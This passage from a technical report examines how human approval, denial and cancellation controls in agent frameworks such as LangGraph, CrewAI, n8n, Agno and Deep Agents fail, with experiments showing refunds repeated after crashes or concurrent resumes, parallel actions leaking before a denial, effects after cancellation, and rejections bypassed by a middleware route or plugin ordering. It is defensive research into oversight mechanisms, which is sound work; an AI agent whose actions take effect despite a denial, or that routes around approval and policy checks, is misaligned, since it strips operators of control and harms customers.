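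In Khan's tests, this was true when a node raised an exception and the same process tried again, but not when the process died. Khan let a task produce its effect, waited until LangGraph 1.2.9 had saved the result, and then killed the process with SIGKILL, which stops a program immediately. A new process resumed the run and executed the task again, so the ledger showed two effects. The same thing happened with simulated crashes on both SQLite and PostgreSQL databases.

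Khan also checked whether the timing of the kill mattered. A run with two tasks saved data five times: a full checkpoint, three smaller records and a final checkpoint. When Khan killed the process after any of the first four saves, the resumed run repeated finished work. After the fifth save, the run was already complete.

Moving the $20 credit into its own node therefore prevents a second credit when the manager answers, but not always when the process crashes. After a crash, LangGraph can run the node again if the step has no full checkpoint, even if the credit's result is already in the database. So the credit needs an idempotency key even though nobody has to approve it.

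The approved refund is somewhat better protected. In Khan's formal model of this failure, LangGraph repeats the work before the gate but reuses the saved result of the approved action. This helps only if the result was saved. LangChain warns that if a node produces an effect but fails before finishing, retrying the node can repeat the effect. If a refund node crashes just after calling the payment provider, a retry can therefore issue the refund again.

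### CrewAI: a duplicate that the saved state hides

CrewAI can organise an agent's work as a flow, in which functions called methods run one after another. After a crash, a flow can continue using either the `@persist` setting, which saves the flow's state, or the checkpointing feature, which CrewAI documents as exactly-once.

Khan tested both in CrewAI 1.15.2 with a flow of two methods that shared a counter. The first method raised the counter to 1, and the second raised it to 11. Khan let the first method finish, made the second fail, and restarted the flow.

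| Test | Final counter | Times the first method ran |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected result | 11 | 1 |
| Restart with `@persist` | 12 | 2 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 11 | 2 |

With `@persist`, CrewAI loaded the saved value of 1 and reran the first method, so the final value was one too high. With checkpointing, it reset the counter to its initial value and reran everything. The final value was correct, but the first method had produced its effect twice.

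Suppose the first method sends the $150 refund and the second sends the customer an email. If the email fails and the company restarts the flow from a checkpoint, the flow's state may show one $150 refund even though the customer has received $300. To discover this, somebody would have to compare the state with the payment provider's records.

Khan found the checkpointing problem in every tested release that could restore a flow, up to 24 July 2026. The duplicate also appeared in every trial in which Khan killed the process instead of making a method fail. However, these tests used flows, and CrewAI's strongest promise to skip finished tasks applies to crews (teams of agents), which Khan had not yet tested. The `@persist` result doesn't contradict CrewAI's documentation, which doesn't specify whether completed methods run again.

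### Sixteen refunds from one approval

Duplicate refunds can also happen without a crash. A manager might double-click the approve button, or a web server might time out waiting for a reply and send the approval again. If the two messages reach different worker processes, both processes may try to resume the same run.

Khan reproduced this by having two processes send the same answer to one paused LangGraph run at the same time. The approved effect happened twice in all ten SQLite trials and all ten PostgreSQL trials. Neither process reported an error. The work before the pause had run only once, and the saved state afterwards showed only one of the two executions.

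Khan then tried up to 16 processes and delayed some of them by up to 25 milliseconds. When 16 processes started together, one approval produced 16 effects in all ten trials, with both databases. If each effect were our $150 refund, the customer would receive $2,400, which is $2,250 more than the manager approved.

Khan ran the test 720 times across two computers, varying the number of processes and the delays. There should have been 720 effects, but there were 3,970. The processes tried to resume 4,000 times in total, and all but 30 of those attempts produced an effect. Duplicates appeared even on the computer with a single processor core, which could not run two processes at exactly the same time.

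These figures show how easily the failure occurs once several answers arrive together. They do not show how often that happens in real companies. If a second copy of the approval arrives after the run has finished, LangGraph ignores it. (A second, different answer can cause another problem, in which LangGraph ignores the change.)

### Why the approval stays usable

LangGraph resumes a run by reading the saved state, checking whether the question is still open, and later recording that somebody has answered it. No single database operation covers both the check and the record. Two processes can therefore proceed as follows:

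1. Process A reads the state and finds the question open.
2. Process B reads the same state and also finds the question open.
3. Process A sends the refund.
4. Process B sends the refund.
5. Both processes record the answer.

Database researchers call this a lost update. PostgreSQL can lock a record while one process writes to it, but this does not help here because both processes have already decided to go ahead by the time they write.

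The gap between the check and the record can be long. LangGraph writes the record in the background while the approved node runs, and other processes cannot rely on it until the step finishes. If the node waits 20 seconds for the payment provider, another process can use the approval again during that time.

Khan measured this with four processes and an approved node that took a set amount of time. The table gives the average number of effects from one approval, which should always be 1.

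| Time the node takes | No delay between arrivals | Delays up to 0.1 s | Up to 0.5 s | Up to 1 s | Up to 3 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost none | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Making the node faster reduces the risk by leaving less time for duplicates, but in the first row, four answers arriving together still produced four effects when the node took almost no time.

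The failure also occurred between two machines. One was next to the database server, and the other was far enough away that each database query took about 450 milliseconds. With a node that took five seconds, the effect happened twice in each of the ten trials, once from each machine. In an earlier attempt with a two-second node, the distant machine always arrived after the nearby one had finished, so there were no duplicates. This fits the measurements in the table.

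A LangChain forum user, bharatnpti, found a related problem in *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL* (2026). The user paused one worker during a language model call, let a second worker finish the run, and then resumed the first. The first worker saved its own version of the run as the latest. The second worker's final checkpoint became unreachable, although that worker had already returned its answer. Neither worker reported an error.

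This is the situation described earlier, where a supervisor replaces a worker that seems to have died, except that the experiment tracked saved data rather than payments.

LangGraph's test suite does not detect the problem because all 89 of its checks for checkpointers use one writer at a time. To demonstrate this, bharatnpti deliberately wrote a checkpointer that accepted any number of writers, and it passed with the highest rating. Someone replied on the forum that this was a real gap and asked bharatnpti to open an issue with LangGraph's developers.

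### Letting only one process use the approval

The usual solution is a compare-and-set, a write that succeeds only if the stored value is still the expected one. Here, a process can claim an approval only if no other process has claimed it. The database performs the check and the write as a single operation, so two processes can't both claim the same approval.

Khan built this into REMIT, a Python package that sits between LangGraph and its database. The first version made the claim when LangGraph recorded the answer, which was too late because the approved node is already running by then. The effect still happened twice in every trial, and the second process received an error only after its effect had taken place.

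The working version makes the claim earlier, when LangGraph loads the saved state:

1. A process asks for the checkpoint of a paused run.
2. REMIT tries to add a row to a table of claims, identified by the thread and the checkpoint.
3. The database allows only one row with that combination.
4. The process that added the row continues. Any other process receives an error before its node starts.

With this version, two competing processes produced one effect in all ten trials on SQLite and all ten on PostgreSQL. Without it, LangGraph produced duplicates in the same series of tests. This version also worked in all ten trials with two machines. The refused machine received its error within 3.8 seconds and left no effect in the ledger. The successful run took about five seconds.

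Khan left this protection off by default in REMIT because LangGraph uses the same operation to resume a run and to look at its saved state. With the protection on, if a dashboard loads a paused refund just to display it, REMIT counts this as a claim, and the manager's approval may then have no effect. Developers can avoid this by marking such requests as inspections, but they have to remember to mark every one.

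A claim also makes crashes harder to handle. If the process holding the claim crashes before it sends the refund, the claim would block every other process unless a rule lets one of them take over. The new process could not determine whether the first had sent the refund, so the runtime still needs a saved idempotency key to prevent a second payment, in addition to the claim that prevents a second use of the approval.

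LangChain describes another design for companies that handle approvals in a separate system. One node submits the refund to that system and saves the job number, and a second node then pauses the run. When the run resumes, that second node uses the job number to look up the decision, without submitting anything. If 16 processes resumed this run, they would all check the same job. No extra refund would go out, as long as the approval system runs each job only once and no later node sends money.

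### Changes in later releases

LangGraph has changed since Khan tested version 1.2.9. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the changes from 3 to 20 November, ending with version 1.2.24. Version 1.2.20, released on 5 November, added a strict resume mode that refuses outdated answers. It also gave each question in a node its own identifier. The Python client gained an option to use the strict mode a day later.

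The strict mode should help when an answer arrives after someone else has dealt with the question. It may not stop 16 answers that arrive together. In Khan's tests, the question still appeared open while the approved node was running, so none of the answers would have looked outdated. To stop them, strict mode would need to check and claim the question in one operation, as REMIT does, and the release notes do not mention such a change.

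Releasebot's list of changes doesn't mention repeated work after a process dies, or several processes resuming the same run. LangChain's November documentation still describes restarting the node as normal behaviour and tells developers to remove duplicates in the outside system or use operations that are safe to repeat.

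## Parallel steps: a denial that comes too late

A denial can come too late even if nothing crashes. Many frameworks let an agent carry out several actions at once, and while one waits for a manager's approval, the others may keep going.

Suppose the support agent answers a complaint with two tool calls in the same turn. One refunds $150 and needs approval. The other emails the customer to say that the refund is on its way, and the developer didn't think an email needed approval. The runtime starts both. The refund waits for approval, but the email goes out. When the manager denies the refund an hour later, the customer has already read that the money is coming.

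Khan calls this a sibling leak because the two actions belong to the same step. It is the main finding of *Stop Means Stop*, which examined what six frameworks do when a person pauses, denies or cancels an agent's work.

### Six frameworks and no language model

Khan tested the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The frameworks organise parallel work differently. LangGraph runs groups of nodes in steps, LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, Microsoft's framework sends messages to several components, and OpenAI's runs the tool calls from one model turn. This kind of leak can't occur in CrewAI because it has no gate before execution.

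As in *Resume Means Resume*, the tests used no language model and counted each effect as one line in a log. Each test was the smallest program that could show one kind of failure. Before running anything, Khan wrote down what would count as a violation:

- A parallel action takes effect while the run is waiting for approval.
- A person denies the request, but the parallel action has already taken effect.
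- Work done before the pause happens again after the approval, as in the LangGraph tests described earlier.
- An effect happens after the caller has learned of a cancellation.
- An effect happens after the caller has received a timeout error.

Each test therefore had a yes-or-no result, and the results were the same in at least three separate computing environments. Tests this small can show that a failure exists and what causes it, but not how often it happens in real use.

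### What happens during the pause

In LangGraph, the refund and the email would go through these stages:

1. The run reaches a step with two nodes. One asks the manager about the refund, and the other sends the email.
2. LangGraph starts both nodes.
3. The first node calls `interrupt()` and stops.
4. The second node sends the email and finishes.
5. LangGraph ends the step and passes the question to the program that started the run.
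6. The manager sees the question and says no.

The program can't deliver the manager's answer until stage 5, after the email has gone out, so even an instant answer would be too late. Khan tested five pause lengths, from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs of each. The parallel effect happened during the pause every time. In another demonstration, the parallel action sent a real web request to a local server, and the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted denial.

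All five implementations with a gate before execution failed this test. They run parallel work in such different ways that a bug in one scheduler can't explain the failures. But they use similar Python and JavaScript features to run tasks at the same time, and Khan leaves open whether the cause is those features or a common design. The leak causes the late denial, so the first two violations on the list are one failure.

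### The leak lasts for one step

The 1,000 random LangGraph workflows mentioned earlier show exactly which effects escape. Each had three to eight nodes and between one and three effects. Khan sorted the effects by their position relative to the gate:

| Position of the effect | Effects that happened during the pause |
|---|---:|
| On another branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
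| Behind the gate on its own branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph lets the current step finish and then stops the whole run. Moving the email one step later would therefore hold it until the manager answered, even if nothing connected it to the gate. This protection is fragile because a developer who later removes a node from the email's branch could move the email back into the gate's step without noticing. The sweep covered only LangGraph, so the window may differ in the other frameworks.

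Other developers want parallel work to continue during a pause. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked LangChain's forum how to pause one branch for a long computing job while the rest of the workflow continued. Someone who replied had tried this on LangGraph 1.2.9 with an independent branch of two nodes. The first node ran because LangGraph had already scheduled it in the same step, but the second waited until the run resumed. LangGraph's rule can therefore let an email in the current step go out too early and also make harmless work in the next step wait, perhaps three days, for a manager.

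### How often do models write actions together?

A tool-calling agent leaks only if the model writes several calls in one turn. To measure how often that happens, Khan gave models ten tasks, with 100 runs of each. Each task had one consequential tool, such as a transfer, and two lookup tools. In the runs where GPT-4o called the consequential tool, it also called a lookup tool in the same turn 14% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

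The rates behind these averages varied widely by task. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75% of its runs on a cleanup task. On another task it never did, while Claude did in 34% of runs. The rates also varied with the provider, the service that connects the program to the model. Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined the calls through one provider, but through another it did so in 8% of usable runs overall and 90% on the cleanup task.

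Khan then took three of the tasks that produced the most combined calls and connected the live models to LangGraph:

| Model | Runs in which an effect leaked | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0% |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 18% |

An effect leaked every time a model wrote the calls together. GPT-4o gave similar results with two other frameworks. An effect leaked in 121 of 300 runs with LlamaIndex Workflows and in 143 of 300 with the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

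The 18% figure does not show what share of ordinary agents' refunds would bypass their approval gates. The models had written a consequential call next to a harmless lookup, so if the gate had been attached to the consequential tool itself, only the lookup would have run during the pause. Khan instead used a fixed graph with the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. The experiment confirms only that LangGraph runs whatever is in parallel with the pause.

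### Why the benchmark looks safer

Khan also ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The models made tool calls in 431 turns, and 71 of those turns included a consequential call. None of the 71 also included a lookup. The models sometimes gathered information in parallel, but they mostly acted one step at a time.

The exception was GPT-4o, which wrote two or more consequential calls together in 9 of the 52 turns where it wrote any. Claude never did this. Writing them together is more dangerous than adding an extra lookup, because denying one action doesn't stop another unless that one has its own gate.

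The difference between the two sets of results comes largely from the tasks. In a customer-service conversation, the agent usually works one step at a time, looking up the order before it changes anything. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it wrote both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these jobs because they had two actions, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in general. Such jobs are not unusual, though. τ-bench's reference solutions include at least two consequential actions in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

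A refund and an email about it are this kind of job. A model may write them in separate turns, but the frameworks don't ensure this.

The models in these tests are no longer current, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer measurements give only part of the picture:

- *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tracked agents that search a mathematics library and submit code for checking. GPT-5.4 wrote three searches at once in 77% of its search turns, but no model ever submitted code twice in one turn, although nothing explicitly forbade it. This matches the habit of reading in parallel and acting in sequence.
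- *E-Bench* (2026) found that Grok-4.5 averaged 2.06 tool calls per turn and Seed-2.1-Pro 1.80, while some other models averaged at least four. It treats a low number as a weakness because more turns cost more money, which gives developers a reason to train models to combine calls. Its average doesn't separate lookups from actions.
- The tests by Deng and colleagues, described earlier, used newer models but checked what a model does after a denial. An email sent beside the refund before the manager answers is a different problem.

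None of these studies measures how often a current model writes an ungated action beside a gated one.

### Three ways to handle parallel effects

Khan argues that a framework has only three options here. The argument assumes that branches of one step can run at the same time and complete their effects independently. It also assumes that a gate pauses only its own branch, and that nobody can answer it until the step has returned control to the calling program. If a gated action and another effect share such a step, at least one of the following must be true:

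- The framework runs effects in sequence, so the email waits until the manager has decided.
- The framework accepts the leak, so the email can go out during the pause.
- Each effect must ask an admission point, a component outside the step's schedule that knows about the pending decision and can hold the email back.

The proof has three cases. If nothing delays the email, it can go out before the manager answers, which is a leak. If the step's own schedule delays it, the effects run in sequence. Anything else that delays it is an admission point by definition.

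The last option covers every remaining design, so the argument is more a classification than a discovery. It is still useful because it rules out a combination developers might expect by default, in which a gate pauses one branch, leaves the other branches' effects alone and guarantees that nothing happens before the decision.

According to Khan, none of the tested frameworks runs effects in sequence. Other tools offer this. Strands Agents, an open-source framework outside the study, lets developers choose between two kinds of pause in Python. A pause on a single tool call leaves the others alone, and according to the documentation, concurrent tools without an interruption will execute. A pause on the whole batch prevents every call in it from starting until somebody answers. The email would then wait along with the refund, but so would a harmless lookup of the customer's address.

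LangChain's ready-made approval component works at a higher level than the `interrupt()` calls in Khan's tests. By default, it combines all the approvals from one model turn into a single question. In a note on the component's code, LangChain says that no tool runs until a person has answered everything, which could cause delays if an automatically approved tool is slow. However, LangChain's JavaScript reference says that automatically approved tools run immediately. A developer who relies on this component to hold back an email should test that it does.

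*Faramesh* (2026) uses an admission point that permits, denies or defers each proposed action. When a manager approves a deferred action, the system updates the stored state and checks the action again under the same rules, rather than releasing it directly. If those rules cover the order's status, the second check could catch a refund that a colleague had paid during a three-day wait.

An admission point lets unrelated work continue. In Pan and Hou's *Agent-First Tool API*, an agent waiting for approval of one risky request can move on to other tasks. But this works only if someone has marked the right actions as needing approval. If the rules let every email through, the agent can still email the customer about a refund that the manager is about to deny. Holding the whole batch avoids that mistake but is slower.

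### Effects after a cancellation or timeout

An operator may also try to stop an action that is already running. Suppose a supervisor cancels the run while a worker is asking the payment provider for a refund. The screen shows "cancelled", but the refund goes through a second later. Khan found this kind of failure in all six frameworks, though not with every kind of tool.

| Framework | Effect after a cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
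|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, with blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, with blocking tools | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, with blocking tools | No; it refuses to set its own timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI | Yes, with blocking tools | The effect happens after the deadline, and the error arrives later still |
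| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes, even with asynchronous tools | Yes |

A blocking tool is a function that occupies its thread until it returns. In these tests, the tool ran on a separate worker thread so the rest of the program could continue. Cancelling the run stopped the code that was waiting for the thread, but not the thread itself.

Python can interrupt a tool written in the asynchronous style while it waits, and cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested such tools. JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt a promise, its usual mechanism for work that finishes later. So whether "cancel" stops a refund can depend on how a programmer wrote the refund function, which the supervisor cannot see.

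The timeout results show that frameworks can do better. OpenAI's framework rejects a timeout setting it can't enforce, so the developer learns of the problem while building the agent rather than after a customer has been paid. CrewAI instead makes the caller wait past the deadline and then returns a timeout error for an action that has succeeded. The caller should therefore treat the outcome of any cancelled or timed-out refund as unknown, not as a failure.

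Khan ranks these failures below the parallel leak because each affects only an action that was already under way. The workflow engine Temporal, which a later section covers, had similar problems with parallel effects, cancellations and timeouts.

### Thirteen public reports

To see whether users had run into these problems, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers. An initial collection had 11 direct reports of failures, and a wider search with 130 candidates added two. Six of the 13 describe work that ran again after a pause, and two describe cancellations that didn't stop the work. The other five concern parallel branches. They come from the trackers of LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex.

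The five parallel reports are weaker evidence than they might seem, because they describe mishandled answers when several questions were open at once. Nobody reported that an action had taken effect while they were still deciding about another, and Khan says the collection does not confirm the leak outside the tests. Such a leak would be easy to miss, since a manager who denies a refund may never hear about the email, or may assume that the email tool was at fault.

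The reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well. LangGraph is probably overrepresented because it has the largest tracker of the six.

### Did anyone promise a full stop?

A framework's developers could object that they never promised to stop parallel work. The manager's decision covered only the refund, and the framework held it. OpenAI documents, roughly, that a call needing approval does not execute and that the run pauses at the end of the turn. On a careful reading, that wording leaves the other calls in the turn free to run.

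Khan replies that the names and documentation of these controls imply the promise. Khan calls the problem a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves it to the maintainers to say whether it is a bug. The documentation does support the claim of an implied promise. LangChain says that interrupts "pause graph execution", and OpenAI's guide says that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Neither phrase suggests that only one branch stops. In the forum thread started by MSJavaScript, one experienced user likewise said that `interrupt()` pauses the whole run and that the rest can't carry on without the paused node.

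Khan also makes a narrower argument, that unrelated branches can carry on but the refund that needs approval must wait. This is convincing when the approval question and the refund are separate nodes in the graph, since a developer who believes the question pauses the graph might well put them in parallel. It is less convincing when the gate is attached to the refund tool, because then the refund does wait and only the email is sent without waiting.

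Khan also cites an open issue in which a LangGraph maintainer asks for better handling of several pending questions. That issue is about a node that reruns after only one of its two questions is answered, so it provides little evidence of whether the maintainers think an email on another branch should wait.

Even if the behaviour is intentional, developers need to know about it. Khan found no documentation for the tested frameworks stating that parallel effects continue during an approval pause. The rule in the Strands documentation is one line long, and a developer who has read it knows that the email needs its own gate.

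## Denials that are recorded and not obeyed

In the parallel cases, the email went out before the manager could deny it. A denial can also arrive in time and be recorded in the right database, but still not affect what the agent does.

A denied action can run even when nothing crashes. Most of the failures in this section are routing faults, in which the program reaches the action by a path where it never reads the denial, and they recur whenever it takes that path. Better saving and recovery can prevent a crash fault, which depends on when a process dies. But saving the denial more safely does not fix a routing fault, because the denial was never lost.

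### LangGraph uses the first answer twice

LangGraph lets a program go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. Suppose a manager approves the $150 refund, then learns that the customer's complaint was false. The manager returns to the saved question and answers no.

Khan tested this with a graph whose single node asked a question. The test program saved the paused checkpoint's identifier and sent that checkpoint two resume commands, first with the answer `True` and then with `False`. Both produced the result for `True`. The outcome was the same with all three storage options and in all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. A user had already reported the problem on LangGraph's issue tracker.

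Khan traced the fault to the way LangGraph looks up an answer:

1. The first command arrives. LangGraph saves `True` as the answer for the paused task and runs the node.
2. The second command arrives. LangGraph saves `False` in the same database, but not under that task.
3. Before running the node again, LangGraph looks for an answer. It first takes any answer already saved under the task.
4. It finds `True` and uses it.

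Afterwards the database contained both answers. The rule in step 3 is meant to give a repeated yes the same result every time, but it also means that a changed answer has no effect. Khan checked this explanation by using it to predict the results of four new tests before running them. All four predictions were correct, including one that three different answers to the same question would all produce the result of the first.

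The fault also appeared with real models. In 80 runs, 40 with each of two Claude models, an agent asked for approval, received it and ran its tool once. The test program then sent a second resume command with an edited decision. In every run, LangGraph applied the first decision again and the tool reran with the old value. In the refund example, a manager who changed an approval to a denial would trigger another payment of $150, unless the provider recognised the idempotency key. A better model would not help, because LangGraph controls which decision is applied.

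LangGraph ignores a second answer that arrives after the run has finished, unless that answer names the old checkpoint. A manager whose denial is ignored gets no sign of it. LlamaIndex Workflows handled a changed answer correctly. When Khan restored one of its snapshots twice, approving the first time and denying the second, each run followed the answer it received.

### Why a repeat can look like a new answer

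If LangGraph treated every command sent to an old checkpoint as a new decision, an approval that a web server or network delivered twice would pay the customer twice. Khan proves that no system can handle both new decisions and duplicate deliveries correctly if the messages carry nothing to distinguish them.

The proof starts from two requirements. A repeated message must have no effect. A new answer must start a new branch of the run, and if the answer is yes, the action must happen once on that branch.

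Suppose the question about the refund is saved at checkpoint 7, the manager has said yes, and the provider has paid $150. The runtime now receives the message "checkpoint 7: yes" for a second time. There are two possible explanations:

- **A repeat.** The manager clicked once, but the web server received no reply and sent the message again. The runtime should do nothing.
- **A new answer.** The customer has returned a second identical item, and the manager has deliberately gone back to the question to approve another $150. The runtime should pay once more.

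Everything the runtime can observe, including the message, the database and the clock, is the same in both cases. Only the manager's intention differs. A runtime that follows fixed rules must therefore do the same thing in both cases, and it will be wrong in one.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the runtime pays with probability p, it is wrong with probability p when the message is a repeat and with probability at least 1 − p when the message is a new answer. The two probabilities add up to at least 1, so in at least one of these cases the runtime is wrong at least half the time.

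Numbering the answers solves this problem. The table shows what the runtime should do with each message after it has handled answer 1 (a yes) and paid the first $150.

| Next message | What it means | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 7, answer 1: yes | A repeat | Nothing |
| Checkpoint 7, answer 2: yes | A second approval | Pays another $150 on a new branch |
| Checkpoint 7, answer 2: no | A changed answer | Starts a new branch without a refund |

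Like an idempotency key, the number must be created once, when the manager decides, and reused on every retry. Numbers also put the answers in order, so the runtime can tell that answer 1 is out of date if it arrives after answer 2. If answer 2 is a no, it prevents another payment but does not reverse the first.

Khan checked a model of LangGraph that stored answers by checkpoint and number, and the model handled repeated and changed answers correctly. DBOS, a library for durable execution, similarly has a separate command for starting a new branch from an earlier step and accepts an idempotency key with each message. In Khan's test of DBOS, a new branch followed its own decision, and a duplicate decision sent to a finished run had no effect.

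The proof does not apply if messages can never arrive twice, or if nobody may approve the same question twice. The second exception suits many refund systems, which could require a new request for each payment and ignore every repeated yes. The proof also does not justify LangGraph's behaviour in the test, where the first message was a yes and the second was a no, so the runtime could detect that the second was not an exact copy. LangGraph's documentation is part of the problem, because it describes sending a command to an old checkpoint both as starting a new branch and as replaying the old one.

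### Workflows that ignore the Reject button

In n8n, a tool for automating office work, users connect steps in a diagram. A workflow can pause until a person answers, but a later step has to read the answer and choose what to do. If the designer leaves that step out, the workflow continues the same way whether the person chooses Approve or Reject.

Deng and colleagues looked for this mistake in 5,606 public n8n workflows. Of these, 267 had a built-in wait, and 221 of those also contained AI-related steps. The researchers selected 100 workflows whose approval paths they could interpret. They ran the part after the approval in n8n itself, once with Approve and once with Reject, keeping everything else the same. They intercepted calls to outside services so they could see each action without publishing or sending anything.

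They could compare the two answers in 59 of the 100 workflows. Of the rest, 33 did not run to an end, two did not perform the action even after an approval, and six did not allow a fair comparison. In 55 of the 59, Reject stopped the action. In the other four, it did not:

- One workflow sent a reply to a customer.
- One put a video in the queue for production.
- One published a post on social media.
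- One took its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved".

The first three never checked whether the answer was Approve or Reject. In the fourth, the researchers changed the word "Approved" to "Pending". Reject then worked, and Approve continued to work.

Four out of 59 is 6.8%, but this is not an estimate for n8n workflows in general, since the researchers chose workflows with approval paths that were easy to interpret. A simple inspection can easily miss the fault, because all four workflows contained an approval step and would have worked for a designer who tested them only by clicking Approve. The replays involved no crash and no decision by a language model.

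### Withdrawn in the conversation, still confirmed in the runtime

Deng and colleagues found a less visible fault in Agno, a framework that asks for confirmation of individual tool calls. Agno stores each pending confirmation separately from the conversation. The researchers gave Agno simulated banking tools and changed the situation after the approval but before the run continued.

In one test, the customer approved a transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer instead. The withdrawal was in the text that continued the run, but Agno executed the first transfer before it processed that text. This happened in all four cases where the first transfer had been approved, with each of the three models tested. The conversation contained the withdrawal, but nothing had revoked the stored confirmation.

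In the other test, the customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then used up part of the money, so the condition no longer held and the approval no longer covered the transfer. Agno still made the transfer in all four approved cases with each model.

A refund system could easily repeat the first mistake. Suppose a manager clicks Approve and then writes in the chat, "Wait, don't refund this one." Anyone reading the chat would recognize a denial, but the payment tool would receive only the approval. The chat program should either update the stored decision before the run continues or display a notice that only the Reject button counts.

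The 24 failures come from four cases in each test, repeated with three models, so they do not show how often real transfers go wrong. Two of the models also reached the confirmation only after the procedure was changed. The results are therefore evidence about Agno, not about how the models compare.

### A rejection that one route skips

Some runtimes obey a denial on one route to a tool and ignore it on another. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* tested this in Deep Agents, an agent library from LangChain. (A harness is another name for what this report calls the runtime.)

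The researchers compared two kinds of review. In batched review, which LangChain's ready-made approval component uses, a person answers one combined question per model turn, and a rejection is recorded only as a message. A component called the router normally detects that message and keeps the rejected call from reaching the tool node, the part of the graph that runs tools. Per-call review applies the person's answer inside the tool node, just before the call takes effect.

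LangChain also lets middleware, extra code that runs between the main steps, send a run directly to the tool node. This skips the router. The researchers tried each kind of review with three routes and three responses, making 18 workflows. These are the results for batched review:

| Route to the tool | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Direct, before the review | Ran before the question | Ran before the question | Ran before the question |
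| Direct, after the review | Correct | **Ran despite the rejection** | Correct |

Per-call review worked correctly in all nine workflows that used it. Deep Agents' own approval option uses batched review, and the rejected call also ran in both tests of that option.

The researchers wrote the middleware that took the direct route, so a developer who never adds such middleware would not encounter this fault. But the direct route is a documented feature, and a LangChain user had reported the same problem. A developer could add such middleware for an unrelated reason, months after someone tested the Reject button.

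### Rules that the runtime stops checking

A denial can also be a rule that somebody wrote in advance, such as "never refund an order more than 90 days old". The same study tested whether two coding-agent harnesses kept checking such rules during ordinary use.

In DeepSeek Harness, one plugin checked each file edit against a policy, and another asked the operator for approval. The harness calls its plugins in the order they registered until one of them gives a final answer. If the approval plugin comes first and the operator approves the edit, the harness never checks the policy.

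The researchers put the policy plugin ahead of the approval plugin and confirmed that it checked edits in observation mode. They then switched it to enforcement mode in the documented way, which registered it again and moved it behind the approval plugin. The policy plugin then checked none of the five test edits, and a prohibited edit went through once the operator approved it. Turning the approval plugin off and on again restored the right order, but the next mode switch undid it.

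The policy plugin blocked a prohibited attempt to read a file, although no warning appeared. Successful work also did not show that the policy was working. In a longer programming task, one model's code passed all 390 existing tests whether or not the policy had checked its actions.

A restart can cause the same fault. In 24 recorded starts, the approval plugin registered before the other plugin every time. If a correctly ordered process crashed, the new one could therefore keep the same settings, saved data and denials but send edits along a route that doesn't check the policy.

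In OpenCode, the other harness, the operator answered "always" when asked to approve one edit. The next edit broke the policy but went through unchecked in all four processes tested, because the saved "always" covered it and the policy plugin reviewed only requests that still needed approval. In two other processes, the operator answered "once", and the plugin kept checking. Revoking the saved "always" restored the checks. The plugin behaved as documented.

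These tests covered selected plugins, and the DeepSeek Harness versions were developer previews, so the results show that the faults exist but not how common they are.

### Allow after Stop

A person can also create two conflicting instructions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes this sequence among the cases that developers should test:

1. The agent asks for permission to run a tool, and the question appears on the screen.
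2. The user presses Stop.
3. The question stays on the screen.
4. The user clicks Allow, and the tool runs.

The late click might be a mistake or come from a colleague who hasn't seen that the run was stopped. Joshi recommends that Stop withdraw every open question, so that the runtime refuses any later answer. Joshi also recommends that the runtime check for a stop before every tool starts. Checking once per step adds less overhead, but the user may press Stop after the check and before the tool begins.

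Each answer should also carry the identifier of its question. If the runtime keeps only one "current question", a click meant for an old refund could approve a new one the manager has never seen.

Joshi lists the late Allow as a risk but does not report measuring it as a failure. The recommendations come mainly from building one private desktop program, Crewroom, whose tests for withdrawing questions passed. A later assessment of Crewroom used a mode without approval questions, so it did not cover this point. The same person built and assessed Crewroom.

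Stop and No also need separate records. Stop ends the run, but it does not mean anyone refused the refund. If the runtime records a stop as a denial, the agent may later tell the customer that a manager turned them down. Crewroom had a related problem after a restart, when the closing process answered an open question with "cancel" and the model received this as a refusal.

### Checking the latest decision where the effect happens

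Because of these faults, the system should check the latest decision immediately before acting. According to Deng and colleagues, version v of a decision should list the authorised actions A_v, the denied effects D_v and the conditions C_v that must hold. Version 1 might authorise a $150 refund for one order if the item has arrived back at the warehouse. If the manager changes their mind, version 2 moves that refund to the list of denied effects.

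Just before calling the payment provider, the worker would then do the following:

1. Read the latest version of the decision.
2. Check that it authorises this refund, for this order and amount.
3. Check the conditions against current data.
4. Use a compare-and-set to mark the refund as being sent, provided that the version has not changed.
5. Send the refund with its saved idempotency key.

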